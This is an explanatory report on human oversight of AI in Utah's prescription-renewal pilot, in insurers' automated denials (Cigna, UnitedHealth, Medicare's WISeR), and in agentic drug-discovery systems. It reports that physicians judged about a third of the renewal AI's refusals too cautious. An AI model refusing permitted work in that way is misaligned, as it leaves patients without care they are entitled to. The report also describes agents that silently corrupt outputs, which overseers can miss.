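When the pilot began, Doctronic's main evidence was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care video and online visits. Its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, a figure that Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported at launch as more than 99%. The study did not test whether the AI could safely renew a drug that a patient had taken for years.

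In the first five months, Doctronic's own physicians approved 91% of recommended renewals at first review and asked for more information about the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one physician approved 97% of all recommended renewals, and Doctronic has publicly cited this figure as its agreement with human doctors. This measure is generous because it counts a renewal as a success even when the first physician wanted more information before approving it.

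The AI did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but results from the more cautious version would then be weaker evidence about the adjusted one. The state says its agreements give companies no incentive to escalate fewer cases. Yet Medical Economics reported that patients the AI turns down can get a free video visit, which uses physician time that Doctronic has to provide.

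Data for a longer period come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. The radio station KUER published the findings on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, there were safety concerns and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

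| Comparison | Share | Problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of all 2,317 requests | 0.6% | The AI did not complete most of these requests |
| 13 of fewer than 600 completed by the AI | More than 2% | Physicians may have reviewed a different number |

The second comparison is probably closer to what a patient wants to know. It does not mean that 2% of patients came to harm, because physicians in phase one could stop a renewal before it went out. But it gives little support for removing that check soon. Nor can anyone combine it with the rule of three to claim a low error rate, unless someone establishes that none of the 13 was serious.

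Who reviewed the prescriptions matters as much as the results. Doctronic's physicians produced the five-month results, and it is unclear from the summary of KUER's report whether they also raised the 13 concerns. The state was only then checking the company's figures, with ten volunteer clinicians and no official auditor. The state promises on its website that the office verifies key figures, and Utah law requires the office to audit companies while their agreements are in force.

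Doctronic has also reported no adverse events. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found vulnerabilities. These results are reassuring about renewals that a physician approves, but they provide little evidence about renewals without that approval. Doctronic also has to report only the harms it becomes aware of, and it may not hear about a patient who feels faint on an outdated dose and calls her own doctor.

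### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter dated 20 April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without these checks, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

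State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to examine the data and comment on future proposals.

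The officials had a good reason not to stop phase one, but their main argument is no longer persuasive once phase two begins. The medical board was objecting to a system designed to work without advance approval. Its complaint about being left out was also fair. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the five-member board overseeing the programme consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors. The state has since set up a joint working group with the medical board.

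The board's description of renewals is harder to accept as a standard for comparison, because only some doctors reassess the patient each time. Others approve a queue of requests with little individual review. A pilot comparing Doctronic with current practice in Utah's clinics could show whether patients would lose much without physician review.

### The missing health record

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) addressed the board's clinical concerns and considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record before renewing a prescription. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, while a full health record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure, pregnancy, new diagnoses, and a hospital's decision to stop a drug that still appears active in the pharmacy record.

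The office considered three options:

- **Option A** would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps, but patients could decline both and give a reason.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended B. It cited an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people who most need another way to renew prescriptions. The office also noted that telehealth companies and pharmacists already supply drugs without a full record. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission.

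This is a reasonable argument against holding AI to a standard that human services don't meet, but the office acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine her, and past test results matter most in long-term illness.

The office's other argument is weaker. It reasoned that a record would add only modest protection because Doctronic's list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which is on the list. It also proposes requiring recent laboratory results for four other drugs on the list: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

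For the three clot-preventing drugs, the office wanted questions about bleeding before each renewal, a physician visit at about 90 days and a review every six months. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines.

In August, Jaiswal and three colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials did not show that the system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. As quoted in Nonalgorithmic, they wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Under option B, Helen might have agreed to share her kidney test, or declined because she felt well.

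### What patients agree to

Doctronic's terms of service also conflicted with the role the state had given the company. According to the May memorandum, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor–patient relationship, and they capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice waiver and lift the cap for renewals.

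In their August article, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages, denied a doctor–patient relationship and required individual arbitration. The state now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but a patient who reads that she can recover only $200 may not seek legal advice.

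A licensed physician's name appears on each renewal. But under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not enforce certain conduct rules against a physician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, if the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the state's assurance that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The provision is fair to the physician because it protects him from discipline for decisions he never saw, but it means Helen can rely less on his name.

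The agreement also exempts Doctronic's software from the usual telehealth requirement to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. Doctronic must log each decision for review, but Helen may have no record to show her doctor if he wants to know what she told the software about her health.

### The case for access and lower cost

Helen may have to wait weeks for an appointment to keep taking a drug that works. Doctronic's proposal reports that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. An online service is open at night and saves a long drive. According to early feedback to the state, it can also help people in several languages. Nonalgorithmic puts the price at $4 per renewal, but Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* lists no current renewal fee. Doctronic's proposal priced a video visit with a physician at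 $39.

Running out of medicine can be dangerous. The state's memorandum cites estimates linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, but that share includes patients who cannot afford the drug. Faster renewals will not help them much, and will not help people who stop taking their medicine because of side effects or forget to take it.

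The state does not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The AI completed at most about a quarter of requests, which suggests that access has improved less than the number of requests implies. Some of the other patients may have reached a physician through escalation, which could itself be a benefit. The state could measure the benefit properly by comparing how many days patients go without their medicine under Doctronic and under ordinary care.

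Some of these advantages can remain with physician review in phase one. A doctor can approve a well-prepared request without seeing the patient in person, so Helen would still avoid the drive. Ending advance review would mainly save doctors time and spare patients the wait for approval. Those benefits may become large if thousands of people use the service, but with fewer than 600 renewals completed in nine months, ending advance review is not urgent.

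### Current phase and newer pilots

Doctronic was still in phase one in August. It had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so at most two medication groups could have reached the threshold of 250 by then, if the state counts completed renewals towards it. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the state could extend it. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November.

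Utah has meanwhile authorised renewal pilots by Legion Health and August AI, and a physical therapy pilot by Expect Fitness. Nolla Health's acne pilot goes furthest, because its AI can recommend a patient's first prescription. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) calls it the first state-regulated path for AI to do so, and reports that doctors must still review every case.

Nolla may use only low-risk treatments applied to the skin. It must exclude or escalate minors, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, and people with severe acne. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. Before physicians can switch to reviewing prescriptions after the fact, Nolla must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and miss no "hard stops", which are cases the rules should block. In the final stage, physicians must review at least 10% of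 cases each month.

These conditions improve on the Doctronic agreement, which names agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no passing score. The definition of agreement also matters, because Doctronic's five-month results would fail a 95% test if only the first physician's opinion counted but pass if approval by either physician were enough.

A severe adverse event in one of the newer care pilots must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and must trigger a return to full physician review. The state also plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the state's effort.

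Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but that is not a finding that the software is safe or exempt. Software that deals directly with patients does not fit the exemption for tools that support health professionals, and the agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. The company has talked to regulators in Arizona about a similar programme, and the law firm Hooper Lundy thinks disputes like Utah's could arise there and in Delaware and Texas.

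## Human review of AI-assisted insurance denials

Physicians in Utah mainly look for prescriptions that the AI should not have renewed, whereas reviewers at a health insurer most need to stop incorrect denials. The insurer saves money on an incorrect denial unless the patient appeals, so it has less reason than a hospital to find out how often its reviewers miss one.

### How an insurer decides

US health plans generally pay only for medically necessary care, which roughly means care that suits the patient's condition and meets accepted clinical standards. In their coverage policies, insurers set criteria for when each treatment is medically necessary. They may apply these criteria before treatment (prior authorisation), during a long nursing home stay, or when the bill arrives. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes prior authorisation as a provider's request for "provisional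 affirmation of coverage".

Suppose Helen's specialist asks her insurer to cover the lung drug. The insurer's software can compare her records with the policy and mark the request for approval or closer review. It can also recommend a refusal, or predict how many days of nursing care she will need after a hospital stay. Traditionally, a nurse screens a doubtful request, and then a doctor who works for the insurer, called a medical director, decides whether to refuse it.

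Helen is 67, so she may have Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, or its private version, Medicare Advantage. Many insurers hire technology firms to make prior authorisation decisions for their Medicare Advantage plans, according to the USC Schaeffer Center.

### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX at the insurer Cigna. It needed no machine learning. The software compared claims with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses, and marked any that did not match for denial. Former employees said that medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor recalled signing 50 denials in about 10 seconds.

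Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes per claim. A doctor who never opens the file cannot correct the software's mistakes, so her d in the formula for review is zero.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. The test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor ruled the test necessary seven months after the blood draw.

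Cigna's own estimates suggest that nobody read the files because proper review would have cost more than it saved. In 2014 the company calculated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial.

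Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that it was "incorrect" to say that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. Van Terheyden did get his test, but he also got the bill, and a patient who has paid one such bill may skip the next test. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures for each doctor. Its members have sued in California, and Cigna called that lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

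### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action.

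The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions. But the subsidiary that built it set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and Potter reports that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, an employee who read the whole file and disagreed with the prediction still had a strong reason to follow it.

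No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The case has moved slowly:

- In February 2025 the judge let some of the claims proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. As Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain, the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinicians would decide coverage.
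- On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of internal documents, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports. They include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors.
- In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for asking the court to certify a class.
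- In August the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence, which can bar damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has accepted. Their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the company missed the deadline by more than a year.

### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

News reports often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

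Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of those that are wrong, and u the share of the other denials that are wrong. The error rate among all denials is then:

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Nobody knows the error rate among denials that were never appealed. If 0.2% of denials are appealed and 90% of those are reversed, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, even if every reversal corrected a real error. The 90% figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how many of the other denials were wrong.

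Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more informative. Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed roughly 300,000 denials, or at least 9.6% of the total. The true error rate could be far higher, because most denials were never appealed.

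Denials that patients don't appeal are not necessarily more accurate than those they do, because a patient who is too ill or confused to fill in a form may have the strongest case. A reversal does not always mean that the reviewer made a mistake, since the doctor may have sent in a missing test result with the appeal. An insurer can also uphold a wrong denial, as Cigna did at van Terheyden's first appeal.

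Measuring the error rate would require a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. Independent clinicians would read the records the insurer had at the time, without knowing what it decided. Mixing in some approvals would make the decisions harder to guess. If the clinicians judged 80 of 400 denials wrong, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a margin of about four percentage points. At half an hour each, reviewing those denials would take 200 hours, which is manageable for an insurer that issues hundreds of thousands. A second review that included the documents the insurer lacked would show how many of the denials judged correct resulted from missing paperwork.

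### What the law asks of the reviewer

Some states required careful review of claims before recent AI laws dealt with software directly. California's regulations called for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation," and the state's former insurance commissioner told ProPublica that a review lasting seconds could hardly comply.

| Rule | In force since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | January 2024 | The plan considers the patient's history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise reviews a refusal on medical grounds. |
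| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional decides, after considering the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly". |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary. |
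| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each such refusal individually, uses independent judgement and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. |

The Medicare Advantage rules apply most directly to nH Predict. In February 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said that a plan may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end care on the prediction alone. The plan has to reassess the patient first. If Helen still cannot climb the stairs on day 19, the plan cannot end her care just because similar patients went home on day 17.

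Under Nebraska's "sole basis" test, an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature on the software's recommendation is enough to comply. That argument is much harder to make in Arizona. Texas bans even partly automated refusals, which may rule out the recommendation itself. State laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, even when an insurer such as Cigna administers the plan.

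None of these five rules sets a minimum review time or requires a log of which documents the reviewer opened. California makes the software open to inspection, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit how insurers use it. Federal rules set maximum times for many plans, which POZ reports as 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for others. Those limits protect patients from delay, but an insurer with too few doctors can meet them by having each doctor read less.

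A doctor could evade a minimum review time by leaving a file open without reading it, and some denials are simple enough to decide quickly. A record of what the doctor opened and for how long would be more useful. Any regulator who asked for such a record would have seen the pattern at Cigna.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare has required prior authorisation for only a few services. On 1 January 2026 CMS began testing it more widely in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Each state has one technology company that handles the reviews.

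Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company uses "enhanced technology" and clinicians to compare each request with Medicare's existing criteria. A clinician must review a request before the company refuses it on those criteria. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient. Like the state laws, the guide sets no minimum time. From July, companies could exempt doctors who had submitted at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved.

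The payment formula has attracted the most criticism. For each refusal that stands, CMS starts with the average Medicare spending on that service in the region. It subtracts a discount for refusals that would have happened anyway, pays the company 25% of the rest, and cuts that payment by up to 10% for poor quality. The company earns nothing for an approval. If the average is $2,000 and the discount is 10%, the company earns $450 for a refusal if its quality score is high and $405 if the score is the lowest possible.

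CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists safeguards against unjustified refusals. CMS audits the reviewing company's decisions and can withhold its payment or end its contract. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and discuss each resubmission with a clinician. The company loses its payment if a resubmission within 120 days or a later appeal succeeds.

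Resubmission should correct more errors than formal appeals do, but these safeguards mostly depend on someone contesting the refusal. An appeal is available only after the doctor has treated the patient and Medicare has denied the claim, and few clinics will implant a nerve stimulator on those terms. If the doctor gives up, the company keeps its payment even if the refusal was wrong.

Use of the targeted services fell in the programme's first six months, according to a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett summarised in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Compared with other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of the other WISeR services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which is good evidence that the programme caused the drop. However,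 the effect faded in the second quarter. The researchers also could not tell whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful, since refusing requests at random would also reduce use.

The launch went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters CMS sent between January and March confronting four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. In Washington, CMS questioned the company's "denial patterns". Sixteen hospitals there reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. The New Jersey and Arizona companies largely blamed a rushed start.

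Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reads an earlier release of about 1,000 pages as showing widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which published that analysis, had sued to obtain the records. Hanson is more cautious about the later letters, which do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. CMS already has the authority to audit randomly chosen denials, which could settle the question.

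CMS plans to run WISeR until the end of 2031, but Congress could end it sooner. In May, GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating the programme. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The stopgap law that left WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could use the next spending bill to end the programme.

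### Software that can approve but not deny

One proposal would let software approve requests by itself but leave every refusal to a clinician. Kannry, Koski and Toscos (2026), in a paper for an AMIA policy summit, take the related position that AI must never be the sole basis for denying care. An approve-only rule is stricter if it also bars the software from recommending refusals.

The argument depends on who a mistake would harm. If software wrongly approves Helen's drug, the insurer pays for a treatment its policy does not cover, but if it wrongly refuses, her lungs may scar further while she appeals. Quick approval is also the main benefit to patients that insurers claim for automation, and Cigna described PXDX this way.

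Letting software approve requests that plainly meet the policy would also leave clinicians more time for the difficult cases. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a week and has 100 hours of clinicians' time, an average of six minutes per request. If software approves the 800 that plainly meet the policy, clinicians have half an hour for each of the other 200.

Wrong approvals can still hurt patients, because an unnecessary back operation carries risks as well as costs. Doctors may also learn which phrases in a request trigger approval. Checking a random sample of approvals would help with both problems. A reviewer who knows that the software has already approved all the clear cases may also start from the assumption that the rest should be refused. This is automation bias, even though the software has made no explicit recommendation. To test for it, the insurer could mix some clear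 cases back into the reviewer's queue and count how many she refuses.

The rule would do little for patients if requests waited weeks for a reviewer, so it needs a deadline and enough clinicians to meet it. It also needs a different way of paying for reviews. WISeR already requires clinicians to make most refusals, but the companies that employ them earn money only from refusals. CMS reimburses Medicare's regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, and it could pay the technology companies the same way.

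## Where scientists decide in AI-driven drug discovery

A drug company eventually loses money if it pursues the wrong molecule, whereas an insurer saves money when its reviewers miss a wrong denial. The company's scientists can also make and test the molecule, so experiments catch many AI errors that nobody would spot by reviewing the AI's output alone. People still choose which molecules to make, which tests to run and whether a result is good enough to continue. Mistakes in some of these choices can go unnoticed for years until an experiment reveals them.

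### From target to first dose

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for small-molecule drugs. Scientists choose a target, find "hits" that act on it, develop the best hits into leads, and improve the leads until one is ready for preclinical and then clinical tests. The table applies this sequence to a drug like Helen's.

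| Stage | What AI can propose | What tests it | Who decides to continue | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Proteins that may drive scarring | Blocking the protein in cells or animals | Biologists and research managers | Years of work on a protein that matters little in patients |
| Hits | Molecules likely to bind to the protein | Binding tests in the laboratory | Chemists and biologists | Weeks of work on a useless molecule, or a good one that nobody makes |
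| Leads | Changes that make a hit stronger, safer or easier to absorb | Rounds of making and testing new versions | The project team | Months spent improving the wrong property |
| Preclinical | Predictions of toxicity and of drug levels in the body | Animal studies and further laboratory tests | Toxicologists and senior managers | Expensive studies of a drug that fails, or a danger that nobody notices |
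| First human dose | A starting dose and a schedule for raising it | Low doses in closely monitored volunteers | The company and trial doctors, with a regulator's and an ethics committee's agreement | Injury to a volunteer |

A poor choice of target is much harder to detect than a molecule that doesn't bind, which fails a test within weeks. A molecule can bind to the target protein, reach the lungs and prove safe in animals, yet do nothing for Helen's scarring. Ock, Meda and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery*, put the cost of an approved drug at $1.5–2.5 billion and the time at 10–15 years. They attribute much of this to drugs that fail in phase 2 and 3 trials, where companies find out whether a drug works in patients. A target may also matter more in some populations than in others, which is easy to miss when most of the genetic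 data come from people of European ancestry.

### How chemists' judgement trains a molecule generator

Chemists know many things about molecules that they have never written down as rules. A chemist may distrust a chemical group, for example, because it broke down in the liver in an old project. A molecule generator, a model that proposes new structures, can learn from such judgement.

The generator proposes a batch of molecules and a scoring function ranks them. A simple scoring function multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1:

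S(x) = b(x) × h(x)

Here b(x) is the predicted chance that molecule x binds to the target, and h(x) is the predicted chance that the chemist would approve of it. The software gives each chemical feature a weight, adds up the weights of the molecule's features to get z, and calculates h = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z is zero, h is 50%.

A chemist can label only a small share of the molecules, so the software shows her the ones whose labels would teach it most. The simplest rule is to pick the molecules with h closest to 50%, since there is little to learn from asking about a molecule she would almost certainly approve. She answers yes (y = 1) or no (y = 0), and the software updates the weight w of each feature in that molecule:

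new w = old w + η(y − h)

The constant η determines how much one answer changes the weights. Suppose η is 2 and molecule A has only one relevant feature, a chemical group with a weight of 0. Molecule B has the same group and another feature with a weight of 0.4. Molecules C and D have neither. The software presents A to the chemist, who rejects it. The group's weight falls to 0 + 2(0 − 0.5) = −1.

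| Molecule | b | h before | Score before | h after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Her answer also lowered the score of B, which she never saw. The software then rewards the generator for high scores, so the next batch will probably contain fewer molecules with that group.

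This saves time if the chemist is right about the group, but if she is wrong, no experiment will correct her, because the generator stops proposing such molecules and nobody makes them. As with referral by confidence threshold, the software also won't show her a dangerous molecule to which it wrongly gives an h of 95%. A company can guard against both problems by making a few low-scoring molecules and showing the chemist a few that the software is confident about.

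Sundin, Voronov and colleagues tested a more sophisticated version in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (2022). In their main experiments, a program answered in place of a chemist. The two goals were to find molecules with high drug-likeness, a measure of how closely a molecule's properties resemble those of existing drugs, and to find molecules that act strongly on a dopamine receptor. The method improved results significantly with fewer than 200 answers, and a trial with a real medicinal chemist also showed gains. But a program answers consistently, which people often don't.

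In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), by Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 35 chemists at Novartis together compared more than 5,000 pairs of molecules over several months and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The chemists agreed with one another only moderately, so a model trained on all their answers learns a kind of average opinion that some of them would dispute.

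A generator can also produce molecules that score well only because the scoring function's predictions about them are wrong. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024) asked people about the molecules whose labels should most reduce uncertainty about what the generator would propose next. This made the predictions more accurate with both simulated and real experts. None of the three studies followed molecules into patients, so they cannot show whether chemists' feedback leads to better drugs.

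### Agents and approval points

Newer systems connect a language model to generators, scoring software and databases so it can carry out many steps by itself. *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is an insider account of one such system, ChatInvent, which AstraZeneca uses. A chemist might ask ChatInvent for molecules similar to a known drug and for ways to make the best five. A supervising agent divides the request among agents that specialise in design, synthesis and other tasks.

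A chemist using ChatInvent can watch in real time which tools its agents use, in what order and with what inputs. He et al. do not describe any point where the system must wait for approval, but they call for governance that makes its outputs "validated, documented, and reviewable". ChatInvent designs molecules and plans how to make them, so a chemist can still reject its suggestions before laboratory work begins.

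Some errors are hard to see even when someone is watching. During development, the supervising agent sometimes cut long molecular codes short before passing them on. These codes represent a molecule as a line of text. Aspirin, for example, is CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O. Without the last six characters, the code is still valid but describes phenyl acetate, a different chemical, so software that checks only whether a code is valid would accept it. ChatInvent also shows molecules as pictures, where a chemist is more likely to notice a missing piece.

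AstraZeneca's developers fixed this error by letting some agents see the chemist's original request. But each change of language model required at least a week of adjustments and testing. A chemist who has learned which mistakes to look for may therefore have to learn again after an upgrade.

*Democratizing Drug Discovery with an Orchestrated, Knowledge-Driven Multi-Agent Team* (Suzuki, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025) presents OrchestRA, which requires human judgement at fewer points. In the main demonstration, the researchers told OrchestRA to find a drug for diabetes. It proposed the protein HNF1B as the target, and a person approved the choice. The software then designed molecules, predicted how the body would absorb and break them down, and revised them. A fixed rule accepted or rejected each molecule until one passed or the software reached its limit on attempts. Users can also pick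 molecules themselves or give instructions such as "improve metabolic stability".

People who inherit only one working copy of the HNF1B gene can develop diabetes because they have too little of the protein. Yet Suzuki and colleagues conclude that their molecule probably inhibits HNF1B by blocking its contact with DNA, which would be expected to make this form of diabetes worse. This problem could not have been caught when the target was approved. Suzuki and colleagues also mention that the molecule might stabilise the protein's structure instead, and they acknowledge that all their results come from computers and need laboratory tests.

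HNF1B may still be a reasonable target, so the person who approved it did not necessarily make a mistake. Scientists had no practical need to decide whether the drug should increase or reduce the protein's activity until there was a molecule. By then the software was accepting and rejecting candidates by itself, and its scores for binding and toxicity could not be used to settle this. A biologist who looked at the final molecule might have raised the question immediately.

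Cao and colleagues' system, Mozi, also has approval points within the stages. It pauses before important decisions, such as finalising a list of molecules to make. An expert can then approve or reject the result, correct a setting, or return the system to an earlier point. Returning to an earlier point is valuable because a poor list may result from a mistake several steps back, which rejecting the list does not fix.

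In a test run on Parkinson's disease, an expert overrode Mozi's method for predicting where a drug could bind to the target protein and specified the site where a known molecule binds. Mozi then screened 377,760 compounds in about 35 minutes. If the site was wrong, every score from that screening was meaningless, so this decision mattered more than any later choice between compounds. But Cao and colleagues do not report a run using Mozi's predicted site, so it is unclear whether the override helped.

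Experts can also miss problems at approval points. In a run on sepsis, the software that simulates binding crashed on several molecules. Mozi kept the run going and ranked those molecules lower in the final list, although a crash is not evidence that a molecule is bad. An expert who sees only the top of the list will not know that some candidates ranked lower because the software crashed.

### How errors compound

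Cao and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a version of a protein that has nothing to do with the disease. Even if every later step works perfectly, the result will be useless. Even rare errors add up in a long sequence. If an agent carries out ten steps that are each 95% reliable, and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Now suppose an expert reviews the work after step five and repairs 80% of the errors. The first five steps are all correct 77.4% of the time. The expert repairs 80% of the other 22.6%, which raises the share of sound work at the midpoint to 95.5%. The last five steps also succeed 77.4% of the time, so the chance of a sound final result is 0.955 × 0.774, or about 74%.

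The last column of the table assumes that the expert also spoils 5% of the work that was correct at the midpoint.

| Reliability of each step | No review | Review repairs 80% of errors | Review also spoils 5% of correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 73.9% | 70.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 94.2% | 89.6% |

Reviewing the less reliable agent's work is worthwhile even if the expert makes some mistakes, but the same expert does slightly more harm than good when reviewing the more reliable agent. The same arithmetic applies to clinical review, except that the expert here reviews a whole run of steps rather than a single diagnosis.

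Acting on an early review takes less work, which is a good reason to put one directly after the choice of target. A review after step ten that repaired 80% of all errors would produce a sound result 92% of the time, because it would cover every step, but repairing a wrong choice of target at that point would mean repeating nearly all of the work.

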